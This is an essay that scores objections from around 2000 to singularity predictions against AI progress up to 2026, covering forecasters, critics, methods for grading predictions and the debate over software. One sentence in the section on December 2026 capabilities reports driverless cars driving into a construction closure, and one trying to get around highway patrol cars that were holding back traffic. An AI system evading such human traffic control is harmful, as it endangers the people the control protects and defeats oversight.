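# Objections to singularity predictions from around 2000, scored against AI progress to 2026

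## What was predicted around 2000, and who objected?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make change extremely fast, hard to foresee, or both. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) gives two early examples. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth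 century.

In the 1990s, several authors with technical backgrounds predicted new dates for the singularity, mostly by extrapolating trends in computer hardware. Over the next few years, computer scientists, philosophers, biologists and economists wrote objections.

### The forecasts

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented the best-known version of the singularity prediction at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The writer Charles Platt had already pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

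The essay listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depended on hardware, the trend Vinge trusted. But Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, and so expected superhuman machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. Once such machines existed, change would probably be faster than in any earlier technical revolution, and the human era would be over perhaps a month or two later, or a day or two. Vinge also described how the prediction could fail. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design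 work, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never "woke up".

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for speech-recognition software, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in January 1999. He based his argument on Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum buys doubles about every two years. According to the philosopher John Searle's review in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil counted about thirty-two doublings since the first computers of the 1940s. Thirty-two doublings multiply computing power by roughly four billion. Kurzweil thought silicon would reach its limits in about 2020 and another technology would then continue the growth. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the computing power of one human brain by about 2020 and of a thousand brains by 2029. By then, he predicted, machines would say that they were conscious, and people would mostly believe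 them.

A powerful computer still needs a program to be intelligent. Kurzweil expected researchers to find the formulas behind intelligence within a few decades, but his book also offered a shortcut. *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, by the zoologist Thomas Ray, quotes his proposal to scan a person's brain and copy it into a computer "connection by connection, synapse by synapse, neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter." Running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer is now called brain emulation. Kurzweil predicted that people would use it to leave their bodies altogether.

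Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the latest date of the three. *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) described four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade, each with about thirty times the computing power of the last. Moravec compared the first, due in 2010, to a lizard, the second, due in 2020, to a mouse, and the third, due in 2030, to a monkey. The fourth, due in 2040, would reason like a person. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, a timeline closer to Vinge's.

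Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023. The far edge of Vinge's window, Kurzweil's 2029 and Moravec's 2040 all still lie ahead.

### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set out to have Vinge's idea of a singularity properly debated. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records thirty-four invitations, thirteen written comments and a reply from Vinge, followed by two weeks of open argument in September on the Extropians email list, where technological optimists met. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted many of the comments.

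Bostrom commented that "the singularity" could refer to at least three separate things: verticality, meaning that technology at some point develops extremely fast; superintelligence, a mind much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work; and unpredictability, a point past which people can foresee next to nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three. If the first two came true and the third did not, it would be unclear whether no singularity had occurred or one had occurred and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this question purely verbal but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

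They were still doing so a decade later, when Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature and found that the main ones still fell into Bostrom's three groups. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the same material into three schools of thought and added that the modest versions of their claims support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, the claim that progress is smooth enough to predict when superintelligence will arrive is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict anything beyond a certain point.

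Vinge conceded some points in replying to the 1998 comments. Vinge called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. The core idea was that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than progress before. Hanson found this evasive. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson argued that most people will grant that minds far beyond ours might appear over a billion years, but that Vinge had not defended the more distinctive claim that such a change would take only a few years.

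Many critics rejected one part of the package and accepted the rest. These "singularity skeptics" disagreed with one another about nearly everything that a test could settle. Vinge noticed that in most conversations the most common complaint was that nobody could build a machine with a human-equivalent mind, while Hanson's commentators most often disputed the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. The philosopher Max More had no doubt that human-level AI (a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it) would come at some point. He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, and doubted even more that its arrival would transform the world within days or weeks. Searle granted Kurzweil every prediction about what computers would do, but argued that none of it was relevant to whether they had minds.

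### The critics and where they wrote

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had pioneered virtual reality, wrote the most widely read attack on the software side in November 2000 for John Brockman's online magazine Edge. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) used "cybernetic totalism" to name a set of beliefs common among technologists, the people Lanier had spent a career among. The most dramatic of these beliefs was that computers would overwhelm human beings in about 2020. Lanier's main objection was that the believers had confused ideal computers with real ones, which crash for reasons people can't always trace and lock their owners into old design decisions. Lanier also complained about the features of Microsoft Word that guess what the user meant to type.

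Edge printed replies, including one from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks held that people are machines, so he had no objection in principle to intelligent ones, but he had built his career on the view that intelligence grows out of sensing and acting in the physical world. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, had reached a related conclusion much earlier, by different reasoning. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he reissued with a new introduction in 1992, argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a feel for situations, which no list of rules can capture.

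Searle, also at Berkeley, reviewed Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books in 1999. He objected to what he had named "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and doesn't just behave as if it had one. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but Searle argued that the symbols for pieces and moves meant nothing to it. A man locked in a room with a good enough rule book could win chess games by passing out symbols without knowing that he was playing chess.

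In 2002 the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, published *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a book of critiques by Searle and three others, with Kurzweil's replies. Ray, one of the three, worked on digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. He objected that a brain is a chemical organ whose workings nobody can transfer to metal. He did not rule out intelligent machines, but expected any that appeared to be as alien to us as their digital medium. Michael Denton, a biochemist, argued that living things are not machines, because an organism's parts shape one another and depend on the whole, whereas an engineer can design a machine's parts separately. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, had already published an essay also titled *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999) in the religious journal *First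 Things*. The essay defined a machine as a system fully characterised by its physical parts, and argued that humans are not such systems.

The remaining critics took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion. Hanson argued as an economist that a one-time gain in intelligence should produce a one-time jump in output, and that growth would not necessarily stay faster afterwards. Max More expected that institutions, money and the need to cooperate would slow a superintelligence down, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily come to dominate people. He also pointed out that physics and the theory of computation already limit what any machine can do, however clever, so the future could not be wholly unknowable.

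Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of technology, distrusted trend lines and argued that a projection is not a law without an analysis of the mechanism behind it. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Not all the replies were denials. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy accepted much of the forecast and was alarmed by it. The denials fall into six families:

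| Family | The objection in brief | Main authors |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Chips improve on a steady curve and programs do not; people may never manage to write one as complex as a mind. | Lanier, Ray |
| The brain | Engineers cannot copy a brain into a computer, because its functions depend on its chemistry and on the living whole. | Ray, Denton |
| Bodies | Intelligence needs a body and a life lived in the world. | Dreyfus, Brooks |
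| Consciousness | A machine can behave intelligently without having a mind. | Searle, Dembski |
| Dates | Extending a hardware curve does not tell anyone when intelligent machines will arrive, or whether they will. | Chislenko, Ray |
| Suddenness | Even if smarter machines come, change will be gradual, and people will be able to foresee much of it. | Hanson, More, Nielsen |

### How deep learning differs from written software

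Most of these authors pictured software as something people write line by line. Ray measured the difficulty in lines of code. The largest programs of the day had tens of millions, and hundreds of millions looked unmanageable. But he also hoped that evolution inside computers might do what programmers could not. Searle discussed neural networks only briefly, to remark that they can't compute anything that an ordinary symbol-shuffling machine can't. That is true, but a neural network's program comes from training instead of being written by people.

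In a reply to More, Vinge imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never come, and invented a law as the explanation, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount. Vinge suggested watching how programs were made. Vinge would bet on the Counterpoint if people went on engineering deterministic programs, but thought the singularity was probably on its way if the most powerful machines began to get their results by non-deterministic, biological methods. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI, loosely fits the second description.

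In the older style of junk email filter, a programmer writes every rule the program follows, such as blocking messages that contain certain phrases and allowing messages from known addresses. When senders change their spelling, the programmer adds a rule.

Deep learning replaces the rules with numbers. A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. They start out random, so the untrained network produces gibberish.

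To train a language model, a computer takes a stretch of text, say "the cat climbed the", turns it into numbers and runs them through the layers. At the far end the network gives a probability for every word that might come next. (Real systems use fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Suppose the next word in the text was "tree" and the network gave it a probability *p* of 0.02. The error is −ln *p*, which comes to about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 the error would be about 0.7, and at certainty it would be zero. The computer then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each parameter *w*, how much the error *E* would change if *w* went up slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in whichever direction lowers the error:

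*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step on one stretch of text after another, for trillions of words. Whatever the network needs to guess the next word well ends up in its parameters, because training keeps the changes that improve its guesses. Nobody tells it any grammar, or what a cat is. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's judgments of which answer is better, and on mathematics and programming problems whose results a computer can check. The prediction error falls so regularly as networks, data and computation grow that researchers have fitted formulas to it, called scaling laws.

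People still write the code that defines the network's layout, trains it and runs it on thousands of chips. But its behaviour depends on its parameters, which nobody wrote and nobody can simply read. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. When a trained network misbehaves, there is no responsible line of code that a programmer could in principle find, as there is in an ordinary program.

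### What AI could do in December 2026

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as AI agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence because a proof is either right or wrong. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. That conjecture dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function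 that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

Then, on 4 December, six papers from OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. According to GeekRadar's December 2026 article *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, OpenAI's model constructed "exotic" spheres that match continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, but they accepted that AI can now solve major ones.

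Performance elsewhere is less even. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in June 2026, described experiments in which AI out-persuaded debate champions in conversation. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week in American cities and, by the company's own analysis, have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. That month California barred the cars from its freeways after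 several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

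## How can a twenty-five-year-old objection be scored fairly?

Scoring an objection fairly requires first working out which events it ruled out. Few critics named a task that machines would fail at, and fewer gave a date. Some argued that a particular method would not work, and others that success would not mean what the optimists thought. A list of what AI can do in 2026 is therefore not enough to determine which critics were wrong.

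### Turning an argument into a prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed a method for assessing AI predictions. They count any statement about future AI as a prediction if it is falsifiable, meaning that believing it has to change what a person expects to see. They sort predictions into four types.

- Timelines give a date for a milestone, as Kurzweil did for the $1,000 computer with the power of a brain.
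- Scenarios say what will follow if some condition holds. Their example comes from Hanson, who wrote in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it was easy to copy and cheap to run.
- Plans say that a method will reach its goal if someone tries it. Brain emulation is one example.
- "Issues and metastatements" are claims about obstacles facing some or all approaches to AI, including claims that AI is impossible, and general claims about the whole field.

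The optimists of 2000 mostly offered timelines and plans, while most of the objections described obstacles to a particular approach. The two sides are hard to compare because a timeline can be checked when its date arrives, but an obstacle may stop mattering if engineers take a different approach.

Even an abstract argument usually has some testable content. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence." The system can't prove it, yet Lucas held that people can see it is true. His argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, so no machine could refute it. But the intuition behind it seems to be that such sentences cause real trouble for anyone building an AI. From that, Armstrong and colleagues extract the weaker,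 testable claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They also find that Lucas tacitly assumes a real program is more like an ideal reasoner who proves everything provable than like a fallible person.

Some objections leave little to score. Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That would still be true if a program outperformed every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

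In both cases the testable claim is weaker than the original argument seemed, and a scorer who favours one side can abuse this. Armstrong and colleagues cite Schopenhauer's satirical advice to win arguments by stretching an opponent's claim as far as it will go and narrowing one's own. They recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of an argument before asking whether it is true. They think it is tolerable that the person who made the argument may not accept that version.

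They tried the method on five well-known cases. They found Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI remarkably accurate but overstated, and they drew three testable claims from Searle's argument about understanding. Because 2009 had passed, they could check Kurzweil's forecasts for that year more directly.

### Six ways of marking Kurzweil

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues broke the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Each volunteer rated the statements in a random order. Kurzweil had obviously picked 2009 because it was ten years away, so anything true by 2011 counted as true.

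Every volunteer rated at least ten statements and one rated all 172, for a total of 531 assessments. Of these, 146 (27%) were "true", 82 (15%) "weakly true", 73 (14%) "weakly false" and 172 (32%) "false". The volunteers couldn't classify the other 58 (11%). Adding the "true" and "weakly true" percentages gives a success rate of 42%. Averaging across volunteers instead of across assessments changed the results by about one percentage point, so the volunteer who rated every statement did not skew them much.

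A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports their combined scores as 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. That test was neither blinded nor randomised, so the 2014 paper gave it less weight.

Kurzweil rated his own predictions much higher. Early in 2010 he claimed that 102 out of 108 were correct. According to the journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil counted 89 of these as "entirely correct" and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions, of which he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

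Armstrong ran a similar test in 2020 on the forecasts for 2019, this time with 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned ratings, and 24 of those rated the complete list. They made 3,078 assessments in total and were told to judge 2019 as it was, ignoring the pandemic that followed. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020) reports that they rated 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with 10% undecided. The raters were unanimous on only five statements, all rated false and all about virtual reality or touch at a distance.

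Dan Luu gave the lowest mark in a 2022 essay that reviewed the records of well-known futurists. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admirer had cited to support the 86% figure.

| Who did the marking | Forecasts marked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
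| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The first four rows cover the same forecasts in the same book, yet the number of predictions ranges from 108 to 172. How a marker divides the text affects the score. Kurzweil wrote, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, then wondered in the comments whether the second deserved a point. Marking whole passages makes points harder to earn. If a passage makes four independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 24%.

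Kurzweil's generous readings of his own predictions explain more of the gap. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. Rennie objected to a similar defence of a 2005 prediction that computers would "disappear" by 2010, arguing that if smartphones counted as disappearance, it had already happened when Kurzweil made the prediction.

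None of these percentages comes with a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were specific, but they admitted this was subjective, and nobody had scored a comparable set of other people's forecasts from 1999. A correct prediction may also have been easy to make. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that people would use computer networks for everyday business, yet Rennie found a 1987 newspaper report that the French were already doing so on almost three million terminals. The 2014 paper concluded that Kurzweil's model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgment, because the way he scored his own predictions suggested that he learned little from feedback.

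### Rules and verdicts

Dividing an essay into separate claims is still the best place to start. Lanier could be right that software breaks easily and wrong about what follows from that, and a single mark for the whole essay would hide this. To avoid the problem with the roads, a claim should get its own verdict only if it is substantial and could have turned out differently from the claims around it. For the same reason, adding up the verdicts on each author's claims and comparing the totals would mean little.

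A fair score uses the claim as the author wrote it at the time, with its qualifications, because later explanations tend to improve on it. Popular quotations can be even less reliable. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced several famous examples of AI hype to their sources. *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Another pioneer, Herbert Simon, did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

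Reading the original does not remove hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was inevitable and that people should have expected it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The researchers proposing the project hoped that ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were as expert as anyone alive, and they had divided the problem sensibly. By any reasonable measure, their proposal should have looked more reliable than the objections of Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, but Dreyfus turned out to be closer to the truth. Muehlhauser tried to imagine reading Dreyfus in the 1960s and guessed that he would have found the argument persuasive, though he was not confident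 of it. A verdict therefore records only whether a claim came true, not whether it was sensible to believe at the time.

The verdict also depends on when someone gives it, so one given in December 2026 may later change. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that none of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal had been successfully completed. Twelve years later, machines use language fluently. Kurzweil's marks may change too. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that several of his software predictions, including live captions and translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years.

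Another rule is to score predictions about whether superhuman machines will arrive separately from predictions about how they will. Vinge drew this distinction in 1983, in an early statement of the singularity idea. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he held that nobody could yet predict which technical process would produce the singularity and that the process was "not important". On that view, a forecast of superhuman machines can come true in a way its author never considered. Likewise, a critic who said that copying brains would fail can be right about that even if machines become intelligent some other way.

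The reasons behind a prediction also matter when scoring it. Kurzweil expected most teaching to take place at a distance by 2019. This did not happen by then, but in 2020 the pandemic closed schools and most teaching was remote for a while. He earns no credit for that because it was a coincidence.

The optimists and their critics have to meet the same standard, which is harder to apply when some of them are famous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that someone else made the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether the assessment changes. Kurzweil's National Medal of Technology has no bearing on whether his claims came true, and neither does the fact that Denton's essay came from a publisher known for promoting intelligent design.

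Five verdicts cover the possible results:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The claim came true for roughly the reason its author gave. | Kurzweil: in 2019 people use strong encryption, but privacy is still a major issue because databases record nearly every move they make. |
| Half right | The argument's premise held but its conclusion failed. | Kurzweil: computers will keep getting smaller and cheaper, so by 2019 phone calls will routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. |
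| Failed | Events have contradicted the claim. | Simon, in 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years. |
| Still open | The test has not yet come. | Moravec: robots will reason like people by 2040. |
| Not a forecast | No observable event could have contradicted the argument. | Searle: a computer could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. |

A forecast that gives a probability needs different arithmetic, since a 30% chance is not wrong just because the event happened.

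### Claims that something will never happen

Armstrong and colleagues open their discussion of prediction types with a Boeing engineer's remark about the 247, an airliner that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." One bigger plane was enough to refute the prediction, but if it had been true, no one could ever have confirmed it.

Likewise, any claim that machines will never do something can be scored "failed" or "still open" in 2026, but not "borne out". Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, and a claim like that can be borne out but can never fail. A simple count of successes and failures would therefore favour people who said "someday" over people who said "never", however well either had reasoned. Fisher and Severini list the choice of time frame among the main non-technical questions that divide believers in transformative AI from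 doubters.

Critics can also remove the imbalance by dating their predictions, though the critics of 2000 seldom did. A prediction that something won't happen before 2030 can be proved right as well as wrong. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that extend to 1 January 2050. A year later he began scoring them in public, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

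A claim scored "still open" may be more likely true than false, or the reverse. The law of conservation of energy implies that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work, and each failed attempt to build one makes the law a little more credible, although no number of failures can prove it. Similarly, how much support a "never" claim has gained since 2000 depends on how hard people have tried to refute it. A machine's failure at a task after years of well-funded effort is some evidence for the claim, but the passing years add very little if nobody has tried.

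### An example: Thomas Ray's billion lines of code

The largest programs Ray knew of were operating systems and telephone network control systems, which had tens of millions of lines. He wrote that "at present it seems unlikely" that people could produce and manage software with hundreds of millions or billions of lines. He added that there was no evidence that anyone would ever be able to design and build intelligent software.

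Only the first of these two claims is about size. It has no date, and the words "at present" and "seems" make it an expression of doubt rather than a claim of impossibility. The most reasonable testable version is that people could not write and maintain software ten or a hundred times larger than the largest of Ray's day.

Judged by the number alone, Ray was wrong. Google has reported that in January 2015 its main code repository, where its programmers keep their shared work, held about two billion lines in nine million source files. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 programmers used it, which comes to about 80,000 lines each. In a typical week of 2014 they changed around 15 million lines, roughly the size of the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

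But the repository may not be one piece of software. According to Engadget's *Google's codebase is ludicrously huge for good reason* (2015), it contains the code for all of Google's services, from Gmail to Slides. Nobody runs all of it as a single program, and each directory has its own owners, who decide which changes to accept. Ray's examples were single systems, so the fairest comparison is with another single system. Windows XP, released in 2001, had about 45 million lines of code according to ZME Science, which is still within Ray's "tens of millions".

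But much of Google's code is interdependent, unlike the books in a library. Its programs share components, and almost everyone works on the same current version. A programmer can rename a function across thousands of files in one step. After almost every change, an automated system rebuilds and tests whatever depends on the changed code, and another system can undo a change that causes widespread damage. Potvin and Levenberg say the repository meets the definition of an "ultra-large-scale" system. Google had to write its own tools to run it because, after several years of experiments, it had found none on the market that could handle it.

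On the reading closest to his words, Ray's claim failed. He wrote about what people could "produce and manage", and Google produces and manages two billion connected lines of code. A narrower reading is that nobody could build one program of that size in which every part has to work with every other, as the parts of a mind presumably do. Google's repository does not test that claim, so it is still open.

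AI developers have not had to test Ray's second claim, about intelligent software, either. It assumed that people would have to design such software, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from training.

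## Did bad software hold machines back?

Ray's doubt about billion-line programs was one version of a common complaint that forecasts based on chips left out the harder problem of software. Around 2000, chips were improving on a dependable schedule, but software was not. Lanier made this case at the greatest length, and he asked readers to judge it separately from his more provocative views on culture and consciousness, which makes it easier to score.

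### Lanier's case

Lanier disputed the idea that programs would improve along with chips, but he did not dispute the hardware forecasts. He guessed that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, and he did not think it irrational to ask whether such a machine could do what a brain does. But in his view programs had not improved so far, and he called this the "Great Shame" of computer science. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever the new hardware provides. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition, translation and large databases had all improved.

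Lanier's example for non-technical readers was a search program. In about 1990, he had a laptop with a program that indexed all his files so that later searches would be quick. Building the index took about an hour. Ten years later, his laptop was far faster and held far more, but he had to leave the same job running overnight.

Part of the explanation is that, for many tasks, doubling the size of the problem more than doubles the work. A program that compares every file with every other file makes roughly *n*²/2 comparisons for *n* files, so a thousand times as many files means a million times as much work. Even if the processor is also a thousand times faster, the job takes a thousand times as long as before. Lanier's laptop was also slowed by its disk. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read it, so the processor spent its time waiting for data.

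Lanier also argued that software is brittle. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote, and one wrong character can stop an entire program. As a program grows, more of it is legacy code, which programmers wrote years earlier for other purposes, and more work goes into fixing small incompatibilities between the pieces. Programmers could spare their successors this trouble by planning ahead, but planning is slow and expensive, and companies rush to release new versions for each generation of chips. Lanier suspected that some of this would happen even if the programmers were not human.

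This mattered to the singularity because someone would have to write the program that gets machines to design better machines. According to Lanier, humans had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software." Believers therefore hoped that software would write itself, usually through artificial evolution, in which a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that perform best. Lanier took part in this research and enjoyed it, but more than a decade of work around the world had produced nothing that improved software in general.

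Some of Lanier's colleagues had a different idea, which looks more interesting now than it did then. They thought that someone might run a neural network, even on a computer stuck with an old operating system such as Linux, and that the network might grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system. Lanier rejected this, arguing that software and living things both consist of layers that change at different speeds, and that the slow layers usually determine what the whole can do. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like other applets.

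Lanier concluded that if the next half-century of software resembled the last, computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers". His prediction therefore runs to about 2050. If Moore's law held for another twenty or thirty years, he expected that maintaining the world's computers would occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks." He found this partly reassuring, because bad software would also hinder anything dangerous.

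But Lanier left open the possibility that new ideas could overcome these problems. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to outrun them "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements." Soon afterwards, in *Postscript Re* (Lanier, 2000), he added that fundamental intellectual achievement was not inexorably speeding up.

Two of the other critics made shorter versions of the argument. Ray pointed out that chips become more powerful because manufacturers fit more and smaller components onto them, not because the designs become exponentially more complex. He accepted that computers would someday match the brain's raw power, but argued that raw power is not intelligent until something organises it, and that "the organizational complexity of software" had no equivalent of Moore's law. He thought the failure rates of the most complex machines of the day, including space probes,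 operating systems and the Pentium chip, were already alarming.

Chislenko imagined that researchers in 1998 could model the intelligence of a small insect. Forty years later, with a million times the memory and speed, they would only have many simulated insects running very fast. To get anything more intelligent, they would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve.

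### Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of focusing so closely on current difficulties that one misses where the whole field is going. His example was scientists' 1985 plan to transcribe the human genome within fifteen years. Sceptical biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome, and the rest seemed likely to take centuries.

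Kurzweil suggested that anyone who thought old computers were better should go and use one. He attributed any remaining slowness to users demanding more from their programs. He compared a $5,000 speech-recognition package from 1985 with a $50 one from 2001. The first had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, required three hours of training on its owner's voice and could not handle continuous speech. The second had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, required five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. He also denied that complex software had to be fragile. Programs were already landing aircraft and monitoring patients in intensive care, he said, and he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software.

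Kurzweil's estimate of the overall trend helped his case less. He thought the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every year. From 2001 to 2026, those rates would make programmers about eighteen times as productive and let a dollar buy more than thirty million times as much computing power. His estimate answered the charge that software was not improving at all, but he conceded that hardware was improving much faster. Lanier and Ray agreed with him about that, so the real disagreement was over whether progress in machine intelligence depended on programmers.

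Kurzweil thought bad software would not hold machines back, because people would not have to write most of it. Engineers in his field, pattern recognition, used what he called self-organising methods, including neural networks. These let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicit logic, and behave in subtle ways its designer had not predicted. He offered the brain as proof that this was possible. By his estimate, the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a description of the brain's connections would take a million times more than the genome holds. Most of that detail has to come from growth and experience, so a short program that can learn can produce something much more complicated than itself.

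His main plan was to study the brain region by region and copy its methods, and he expected the software to be ready around 2030. He said learning was no easy shortcut and did not claim it would be enough.

### From writing to training

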